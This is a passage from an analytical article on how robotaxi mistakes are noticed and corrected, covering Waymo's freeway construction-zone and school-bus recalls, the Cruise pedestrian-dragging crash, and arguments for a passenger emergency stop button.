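Nothing the couple did seems to have worked. The police didn't get the car to stop on the freeway either, although Waymo says its cars recognise sirens and police lights and pull over "as appropriate".

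It isn't clear whether anyone at Waymo knew about the problem before the car sped up. CBS News reports that the couple first heard from a representative after the car had stopped. But in posts written at the time and reproduced by Guessing Headlights, Slade said that just before the car tried to merge, "a remote operator or something" had told them to keep their seatbelts on. Both accounts could be correct if the voice Slade described was a recording. If it was a person, someone at Waymo may have been connected to the car when it drove into the construction zone.

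The couple had much more time than the driver in the theory section's lorry example, who had about 2 seconds to start braking. With a brake pedal, one of them could have responded in 1.5 seconds and stopped the car from 70 mph in another 4.5 seconds. They didn't need to know why the car had gone wrong. They understood enough to act, but they had no control that would work quickly.

Using "Pull over" might not have helped, because the software that had just driven into a construction zone would also have chosen where to stop. It might not have identified a safe place until after the next exit, which is roughly where the car stopped anyway.

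Waymo offered the couple three free rides worth up to $40 each. It also suspended freeway rides and recalled its software, but further incidents led California to ban the company's driverless cars from freeways in November.

### Circles, oncoming traffic and sleeping riders

Other passengers had more time but still struggled to get help. Mike Johns filmed his Waymo driving in circles around a parking lot. He told Fortune (2025) that after the first couple of circles he suspected a friend was playing a prank. He realised only later that it wasn't a joke, and a support agent came on the line. The delay was harmless in a parking lot, but it shows that a passenger may notice strange behaviour without recognising it as a malfunction.

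In February 2026, Tyler Crawford recognised that his Waymo was on the wrong side of the road in Austin and filmed himself telling the company's support staff. The first representative transferred him to a colleague, who apparently couldn't hear him, and Crawford said he would get out and sort it out himself. He wrote that it took more than five minutes to reach someone who could help, Samuels reports in *Austin Rider Says Waymo Wouldn’t Stop Veering Into Oncoming Traffic*. This is only Crawford's account, since Waymo hadn't responded when the article appeared.

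Sometimes passengers need the car to move rather than stop. In January 2026, a man in San Francisco spent about six minutes punching the windows of a stationary Waymo and threatening to kill the three people inside. Hoodline's *When Waymo's Safest Feature Becomes a Trap* (2026) says the car drove off only once he had moved far enough away.

A human taxi driver would probably have tried to get away sooner. Philip Koopman, a self-driving safety specialist, told Gazetteer SF that human drivers are "the captain of the ship" and asked who takes that role when a computer can only navigate traffic.

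Some passengers can't respond to a car's mistakes because they are asleep. Ditto Kasendar fell asleep on the way home from a birthday party late one night in 2025, and Los Angeles firefighters opened the door and asked if he was OK. The Star's *Robotaxi riders are falling asleep, sparking frantic 911 calls* (2026) describes his case as one of several. The car may not have made a mistake, but a sleeping passenger wouldn't have noticed one.

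### How rare these rides are

Waymo provides over half a million rides a week, so a handful of alarming accounts is weak evidence of how often its cars make mistakes. Federal records are better evidence for construction zones. Roads & Bridges' *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?* counts 13 cases of Waymo cars entering closed freeway construction areas, six in Phoenix and seven in the San Francisco Bay Area. They happened between 11 April and 18 May 2026, according to AI Incident Database's *Incident 1547*. At half a million rides a week, that is about one per 200,000 rides, although the rate per freeway ride must have been higher.

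Slade's ride received far more attention than the other twelve cases, probably because he had a video and was willing to talk about it. Reporters have little reason to cover a passenger who taps "Pull over" and gets out safely a minute later. These accounts therefore can't show how often the controls work, and they probably make the controls look worse than they are.

Passengers' accounts are useful mainly because they reveal mistakes, like the one on Slade's ride, that statistics on serious crashes leave out. Koopman criticised such statistics for this omission in Moneywise's *‘We’re going to die right here in the Waymo’*, citing Waymo cars that drove into flooded roads.

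### Whether passengers should have an emergency stop

Slade and Crawford both saw a serious mistake that their cars didn't correct, and both had time to press a button. Some riders want one, including a user interviewed by Deng and He who asked for a "real and physical button" to call for rescue. She worried that a network problem might block a request for help.

*A Study on Anxiety about Using Robo-taxis* (2020) describes a South Korean field test in which passengers rode in a car whose human driver sat hidden behind a partition. They had one button to stop the car and another to call a control centre. *The Effect of Robo-taxi User Experience on User Acceptance* (2020) describes tests in which riders rated how much an emergency stop relieved their anxiety and how necessary it was. These ratings can't show whether people would press the button at the right time.

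The most obvious objection to an emergency stop button is that passengers would often press it needlessly. Waymo provided roughly 2.7 million rides during the period of the 13 construction-zone cases. Suppose an alert passenger had pressed the button in all 13 cases, and one rider in 10,000 had pressed it for no good reason. (Both assumptions are invented.) There would have been about 270 needless stops and 13 useful ones, so the button would have done more good than harm only if a useful stop prevented at least 21 times as much harm as a needless stop caused.

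That seems plausible on a quiet street, where a needless stop usually delays the trip by a few seconds. It is much less clear on a freeway, where another vehicle could hit the stationary car at high speed. The button would also have been useful for other kinds of mistakes, which this calculation leaves out.

Operators' warnings against misusing emergency buttons may also deter passengers who need help. MOIA, Volkswagen's ride service, has a red SOS/Stop button above the seat that connects passengers to its control centre. MOIA warns that passengers who misuse the button could be excluded from the test programme. Someone like Mike Johns, who wasn't sure at first whether anything was wrong, might hesitate to press it.

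Stopping can also leave the car in a bad place. In 2021, a Waymo carrying a passenger got stuck at some traffic cones in Chandler, Arizona. When a support crew arrived, the car drove away and then blocked a three-lane road (Hawkins, 2021, *A Driverless Waymo Got Stuck in Traffic*). During the San Francisco attack, the problem was that the car would not move.

Passengers may also be drunk or very young. Waymo's *Fully autonomous FAQs* says that teenagers aged 13 to 17 can ride alone in some areas. Operators therefore can't rely on passengers as the main safeguard, and have good reason not to give them a steering wheel. This doesn't justify denying a stop button to passengers who are awake and sober. Having the button leaves a sleeping passenger no worse off, because they won't press it.

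Giving passengers more control could also shift blame to them. One of the Chinese users preferred not to be able to adjust the car's speed, because she thought a passenger who had raised it would be responsible for a crash. Operators and regulators would need to make clear that having a stop button doesn't make passengers responsible for supervising the car.

A reasonable compromise would be a physical button that slows the car immediately and moves the passenger to the front of the support queue. On a city street, the car could then stop within a few seconds. On a freeway, it could continue slowly to the shoulder, and a second press could stop it in its lane if it failed to pull over. The button should work without a network connection and, as far as possible, without the software that may have made the mistake.

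Staff could use a cabin camera to check whether the emergency was real. The EU regulation already requires one if remote operators are part of the car's safety design. Some passengers may dislike being watched. Michigan Public's *Waymo called the cops on teen riders, raising privacy concerns* (2026) describes the unease after Waymo alerted police to two teenagers in one of its cars.

The rules don't yet go this far. The EU regulation requires cars to let passengers request a stop, but the car then chooses the safest place. *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (UN News, 2026) reports that a UN forum approved global rules for driverless cars in June 2026. Under these rules, passengers in cars without a driver's seat must at least be able to request a stop, according to Holzer's *UN Adopts Regulations for Automated Vehicles*. Countries have six months to object to the draft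 regulation (United Nations, 2026), so it can't take effect before late January 2027. Even then, a "Pull over" option in a menu might be enough to comply.

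## Recall and investigation records: how long engineers take to find a cause

Elliot Slade's robotaxi sped through a construction zone for about 20 seconds in May 2026. Waymo's engineers started installing a fix about four weeks later, but by autumn the company's cars were driving into closed freeway lanes again. Engineers have far more time and data than a driver, a passenger or a remote worker, but their job is harder because they have to work out why the car made the mistake and stop the rest of the fleet from repeating it.

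### From a recording to a software release

Suppose a driverless car stops for a school bus, then drives off while children are still getting on. Engineers would usually go through these steps:

1. Collect the car's logs, which include camera pictures, the objects the software detected and the path it planned.
2. Replay the recording in a simulator to see whether the software makes the same mistake again.
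3. Search the fleet's records for similar events.
4. Propose a cause and test it by changing one thing at a time.
5. Change the software.
6. Run regression tests, which check that the new version still handles everything the old one did.
7. Release the new version to a few cars, then to the rest.

When engineers replay a recording with new software, the recorded traffic can't react to what the robotaxi does differently. If the new software waits for the bus, a car that was following the robotaxi may drive straight through it in the replay. The simulator therefore has to predict what other drivers would have done, and those predictions can be wrong.

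With modular software, engineers can correct one program's output and leave the other programs unchanged. If they correct the prediction of what the bus will do and the car then waits, the prediction was probably at fault. They can also run the same recording through older versions of the software to find the release in which the mistake first appeared.

The second method also works for a learned end-to-end model, but the first often doesn't, because the model may have no separate prediction to correct. Engineers can edit the pictures and learn, for example, that the car drives off when a passing van hides the stop arm. They then know when the model fails, but not which part of it is faulty. Engineers usually add examples of the situation to the training data and retrain the model. Retraining can change how the car drives in unrelated situations, so the regression tests have to cover much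 more. Even if the new model works, the engineers may know only that more examples helped.

Rare mistakes take a lot of testing to rule out. If a car passes n independent tests in a row, engineters can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 3/n. To show that it wrongly drives past fewer than 1 in 1,000 stopped buses, they would need about 3,000 encounters without a failure. A simulator can produce that many in a day, but if they are all variations on a dozen recordings, they are not independent and the 3/n rule doesn't apply.

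Researchers have begun to automate parts of this work. DRARL (the 2025 disengagement search) and the object-removal tests Manalu and colleagues ran in 2026 both identify something in the scene that affected the car. In the school-bus example, they would probably identify the bus, which anyone could see from the video, and engineers would still have to find the fault in the software. These tools are likely more useful for sorting thousands of recordings than for explaining one.

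### What Cruise knew overnight

Even finding out what happened can take hours. On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and knocked her into the path of a driverless car belonging to Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company. The Cruise car hit her, stopped, and then pulled forward, dragging her about 20 feet.

Cruise hired the engineering firm Exponent to find the technical cause. The car had detected and tracked the pedestrian accurately up to the first collision, according to IoT M2M Council's *Accident report slams Cruise leadership*. Davina News' *GM Cruise probe finds poor leadership at center of accident response* reports Exponent's finding that, after hitting her, the car wrongly classified the collision as a side impact, so it tried to pull over instead of making an emergency stop. Pulling over is reasonable after a scrape from another car,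 but the pedestrian was underneath the Cruise car.

Exponent also found that the woman's lower legs were in view of one of the car's side cameras throughout. It concluded that an attentive human driver would have noticed the impact and checked before driving on.

Cruise also commissioned the law firm Quinn Emanuel to examine how its staff had responded. The times below come from the firm's *Report to the Boards of Directors of Cruise LLC* (2024).

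| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 9:29 pm | The crash |
| 9:32 pm | The car sends a 14-second video that ends before the dragging |
| 10:17 pm | Contractors reach the scene, and one photographs traces of blood and skin along the car's path |
| 2:14 am | A 45-second video that shows the dragging becomes available, but no automatic alert tells staff |
| 3:45 am | An employee posts the first known message about the dragging, in a channel with 77 members |
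| 6:28 am | An employee posts the full video in the channel |
| 10:30 am | Cruise staff meet NHTSA |

Staff therefore took more than six hours to start discussing the dragging, the worst part of the crash. They needed only another half-minute of video, not a simulator or a theory of the cause. The contractor's photographs had contained strong evidence of the dragging much earlier.

By the time Cruise met with NHTSA, more than 100 employees knew about the dragging. According to Electrek's *Here's what happened at Cruise after the pedestrian dragging incident* (2024), staff tried to show officials the full video, but a poor internet connection interrupted it, and they didn't describe the dragging themselves. On 24 October, California suspended Cruise's driverless permits. Cruise acknowledged that the state's reasons included the company's failure to disclose the dragging at a meeting the morning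 after the crash.

Smith (2024) points out in *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)* that the report quotes Cruise's internal discussions at length but none of General Motors', although both companies were the law firm's clients. Luu, who published a condensed version of the report, thinks Cruise was probably more open than most big technology companies would have been. If so, outsiders may usually learn less about what engineers knew than they did here.

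Cruise updated the software and filed a recall in November, about five weeks after the crash. Once engineers had the full recording, the error was fairly easy to find, because the car had put the collision in the wrong category and then responded as designed for that category.

### Finding the other cases

Engineers need to find other instances of a mistake to judge how common it is and to test whether the proposed cause explains them all. Tesla's response to NHTSA's inquiry into Full Self-Driving shows that this can be slow. NHTSA had asked for every incident in which a car broke certain traffic laws, with a detailed analysis of each.

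A week before the January deadline, Tesla asked for more time. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for PE25012-01* (2026) explains that Tesla had searched its records for words people might use to describe a traffic violation, but the search also returned many unrelated records. Staff still had to read 8,313 records, which would take 28 days at about 300 a day.

The detailed analysis would be even slower, since Tesla expected to analyze only 10 incidents a week. If 5% of the unread records were relevant (an invented figure), Tesla would have about 416 incidents to analyze, which would take about 42 weeks. NHTSA extended the deadline for most of the questions to 23 February and expected a second request.

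Tesla was answering two other NHTSA requests at the same time and could presumably have assigned more people, so these figures reflect its priorities as well as the difficulty of the task. But even with more staff, a keyword search finds only events that somebody described in writing.

Searching the cars' own data avoids this problem but can miss errors in what the software detected. If engineers searched for every time a car crossed a stop line when its software had detected a red light, they would find cases where the software identified the signal correctly but planned badly. They would miss any case where it misclassified red as green, because the log would show a green light. They could find those cases by running the recordings through a better detection program or looking for evidence from outside the car.

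In Austin, the cameras on school buses provided such evidence.

### The school-bus recall

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 20 August 2025 | Waymo releases new software, which reaches most of the fleet in mid-September |
| 22 September | A Waymo drives around a stopped school bus in Atlanta |
| 17 October | NHTSA opens an investigation |
| 30 October | Waymo decides to release a fix outside its normal schedule |
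| 5 to 17 November | Waymo installs the fix |
| 24 November | NHTSA asks Waymo about 19 incidents in Austin |
| 10 December | Waymo files a recall of 3,067 vehicles |
| 19 December | A Waymo fails to stop for a school bus in Austin |
| By January 2026 | Waymo and the Austin schools have collected data together on buses' lights |
| 12, 14 and 19 January | Austin records three more incidents |
| 6 November | NHTSA opens a recall query, RQ26006, to examine whether the fix worked |

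Waymo explained the cause in its recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its cars already had features to keep them from blocking priority vehicles, including buses. The August release changed how the software predicted other road users' behavior. After that, the software sometimes classified a car waiting for a school bus as being in the bus's way, and the car drove on to clear the path. The fix made the car prioritize staying stopped while the bus's red lights were flashing or its stop arm was out.

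This diagnosis is convincing because it explains why the problem started when it did and why cars stopped correctly before driving off. It also shows that modular software can fail without any one part being obviously broken, since improving predictions and keeping out of a bus's way are both sensible.

The Atlanta incident seems to fit. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the car stopped at first, then drove around the front of the bus, close to children getting off. Waymo dates its first known case to the same day, but describes a car that slowed to 5 mph and then continued, so that may have been a different event.

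Waymo's monitoring recorded that first case, but engineers identified the pattern only in October, while analysing why such events had become more common. Waymo decided on the fix 38 days after the first case, and the last car received it 18 days later. NHTSA estimated that the fleet was driving about two million miles a week, so Waymo's cars covered roughly 16 million miles between the first known case and the end of the rollout.

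The Austin schools complained that five violations had happened after Waymo assured them on 5 November that it had updated the software, according to School Bus Fleet. But the rollout took until 17 November, so some of the five may have involved cars still running the old version rather than a failure of the fix.

On 24 November, NHTSA's director of defects investigation asked whether Waymo had developed a fix and planned a recall (Topka, 2025, in *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). Waymo announced a recall on 5 December. Its chief safety officer said the updates had made its cars better than human drivers around school buses, as quoted in KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping* (2025).

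More violations followed. On 19 December, a Waymo slowed but didn't fully stop while an adult and a child crossed in front of it, according to video described in The Independent's *Waymo cars are still breaking the law in Austin* (2026). On 12 January, a car stopped, then drove on after a remote worker gave it a wrong answer. The NTSB mentions another incident two days later involving a bus on a special-needs route. On 19 January, a Waymo passed a bus while children waited to cross, according to Slashdot's *Waymo is Having a Hard Time Stopping For School Buses* (2026).

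### What the recall query shows

The recall query began on 6 November 2026, according to Chen. It covers 2,895 vehicles, and NHTSA said most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo finished installing the fix (Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026)). Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had "received no citations since March 2026" (The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026)).

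NHTSA's finding shows that the problem continued, but the fix may still have helped. The faulty software was in wide use for about nine weeks before Waymo finished replacing it. Nearly a year then passed before the query, including roughly 36 weeks of school. If the fix had cut weekly incidents by three-quarters, those 36 weeks would have produced as many incidents as the original nine weeks. A growing fleet would have added more.

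Austin's figures suggest an improvement. The district had reported 19 incidents by late November, after about 13 weeks of school, or nearly 1.5 a week. By February the total was 24, an increase of 5 in about eight weeks of school. At the earlier rate, there would have been about 12. If incidents are independent, the chance of 5 or fewer at that rate is only about 2%.

But NHTSA can't have based its finding only on Austin's early count, since most of those incidents came before the fix was complete. The agency must know about other incidents, from later in the year or from other cities.

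Waymo's reply about citations is weaker evidence than it may appear, because police can issue a citation only if somebody notices the violation and reports it, and Waymo's own first known case didn't lead to one. The period since March also includes the summer holidays. But eight months without a citation would be surprising if Austin's buses were still filming more than one violation a week.

Waymo also said it supported further discussion of how recalls should work for software that companies can keep updating, according to EcoloAuto's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo* (2026). Recalls of such software are difficult because a filing describes one defect and one remedy, but the software may change many times before anyone can tell whether the remedy worked.

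### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo's cars had problems with construction zones before 2026. NHTSA opened an investigation in May 2024 that covered cars entering these zones, and closed it in July 2025, citing Waymo's recalls (Asianet Newsable, *US regulator closes probe into Waymo vehicles*, 2025). The problem then appeared on freeways, where Waymo launched its service in 2025.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
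|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | Waymo cars drive past ramp-closure signs into planned construction zones in Phoenix, six times in all |
| 20 April | Waymo starts reviewing the incidents, and restricts freeway driving until it has improved how cars respond to closures |
| 18 May | Seven cars drive between cones into closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area |
| 19 May | Waymo restricts freeway driving again |
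| 8 June | Waymo decides to recall 3,871 vehicles |
| 16 to 29 June | Waymo installs new software, and starts returning cars to freeways on 25 June |
| 5 November | Three cars enter a construction zone on Route 101 near Burlingame |
| 6 November | A car tries to pass highway patrol vehicles that are holding back traffic |
| 9 November | Three more cars enter closed lanes |
| 11 November | California bans Waymo's driverless cars from freeways, and Waymo suspends freeway rides in every market |
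| 19 November | Waymo files another recall, covering 4,488 vehicles |

The dates up to June come from NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). In it, Waymo said the cars put too much weight on avoiding other freeway hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. Waymo didn't say how many of the 13 incidents had each cause.

The version that NHTSA received on 17 June described the remedy only in general terms, but the July version lists four changes. Waymo had improved how its cars recognise construction zones, raised the priority of avoiding them, made the cars slow down when they might be in one, and given remote assistants more ways to help. The last two changes are sensible because they reduce the danger even if the diagnosis is incomplete.

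By autumn the cars were entering closed lanes again. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight incidents between 1 October and 6 November, plus the three on 9 November. Waymo said that nobody was hurt and the cars hit nothing. It told The Straits Times (*Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*, 2026) that the cars entered the lanes in unusual circumstances and that it was still working on a remedy.

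The 13 incidents in spring provide less evidence than 13 unrelated failures would, because five happened on one day and seven on another. Since the cars run similar software, a layout of cones that confuses one car will probably confuse others. The engineers may therefore have had only three or four different layouts to learn from. New software could pass a replay of all 13 recordings and still fail at an unfamiliar layout.

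For the same reason, a summer without incidents would be weak evidence that the fix worked. Fourteen weeks passed between the return to freeways and the start of October. Even if no car entered a closed lane in that time, the cars may not have encountered a layout that would have exposed the fault.

The incident on 6 November was of a different kind, because the police were slowing traffic with their own cars rather than with cones or signs. Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, recalls finding such a traffic break confusing at first but staying behind the police cars anyway. A human driver who is cautious around flashing lights can do the right thing without understanding the situation. Engineers could give a car a similar rule, which might prevent some mistakes they haven't foreseen.

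California will keep Waymo off freeways until the company shows that its cars can safely handle construction zones and emergency vehicles, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026).

### Stopping a mistake before understanding it

A driver can brake without knowing why the car is making a mistake, and a company can likewise limit where its cars drive. Two other recalls from 2026 help show how much faster a company can do this than find and fix the cause.

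One recall came after a Waymo car encountered a flooded road in April. Waymo then found that its cars might slow down but not stop for deep water on faster roads (NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026)). The other recall concerned police officers directing traffic by hand. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* (2026) describes a crash in which a car stopped for an officer, lost sight of the officer behind passing traffic, and then moved forward into another vehicle.

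| Mistake | First event | Limits on driving | Software fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passing school buses | 22 September 2025 | None reported | 5 to 17 November 2025 |
| Entering flooded roads | 20 April 2026 | By 20 April 2026 | Still in development at the recall in May |
| Entering freeway construction zones | 11 April 2026 | From about 20 April 2026 | 16 to 29 June 2026 |
| Forgetting a police signal | 8 May 2026 | None reported | Mid-September to 6 November 2026 |

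The limits for flooding were tighter weather restrictions and updated maps (NHTSA, 2026). Waymo had applied them to every affected car by the day of the event that prompted the recall. The software fixes took eight weeks to six months from the first event, and cars without limits could repeat the mistake during that time.

Operating limits work well when the company can identify the dangerous places in advance. Waymo can keep its cars off freeways, but school buses stop on ordinary streets all over a city. The Austin schools asked Waymo not to operate from 5:20 to 9:30 am or from 3 to 7 pm, more than eight hours a day. Waymo refused because it believed its fix was enough, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

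By then Waymo had installed the fix, so its confidence was understandable, but it had only a few weeks of evidence. A temporary limit would have been more useful in October, when engineers knew about the mistake but hadn't corrected it. Waymo could also have programmed the cars to wait at any stopped school bus until a remote worker had checked twice that the bus had finished loading. That would have delayed some trips by about a minute.

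### Why a fix can fail

If the same mistake happens again after a fix, the engineers may have got the cause wrong, the mistake may have a second cause, or the fix may deal with the right cause in only some of the situations where it arises. Each would leave different traces in the cars' logs.

| Explanation | What the logs would show after the fix |
|---|---|
| Wrong diagnosis | The mistake is about as common as before, and the supposed cause is often absent |
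| Second cause | The mistake is rarer, and the remaining cases follow a different sequence |
| Incomplete remedy | The mistake is rarer, but the original cause still appears in some situations |

In the school bus case, a completely wrong diagnosis seems the least likely possibility, because Waymo's account fits the timing and incidents in Austin seem to have become less frequent after the fix.

There is good evidence of a second cause in at least one case. The car on 12 January was uncertain about the signals and moved only after the remote worker answered, whereas the recall concerned cars that stopped for a bus and then tried to get out of its way. Waymo also collected data on different light patterns with the Austin schools, which suggests that its engineers suspected a problem with recognising the signals.

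The error on 19 December is harder to classify. The car may have failed to recognise the signals, or it may have started to stop before its software calculated that it was in the bus's way. The second explanation would mean the remedy was incomplete. The video could look the same in both cases.

Education Week (2026) reports nine incidents in Atlanta since May 2025, but the total doesn't show whether any happened before 20 August. If any did, the August release can't have caused those, and the cars had another problem from the start.

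An incomplete remedy or a further cause could plausibly explain the autumn incidents in construction zones. Waymo had named two causes in June, and its engineers may have corrected them only for layouts like those in Phoenix and the Bay Area. The June recall covered only Waymo's fifth-generation driving system, while the November recall also includes the sixth. Differences between the systems could matter if sixth-generation cars were involved in the autumn, but no public account gives the cars' generation.

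Public records show when a company knew about a mistake, when it acted and whether the mistake happened again. They are much weaker evidence of causes, because the company writes the explanation and outsiders can't replay the recordings. In its filings on school buses and construction zones, Waymo left the form's box for the cause empty and explained the cause in the description of the defect instead.

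NHTSA is better placed than the public to find the causes of the later incidents because it can demand logs, and it has said it will look for them in its recall query. Engineers could test the main question directly by switching off the features for clearing a priority vehicle's path and replaying recordings of school-bus incidents from after the fix. If a car still drove past the bus, those features couldn't be the only cause. If it waited, the fix had left part of the original fault in place.
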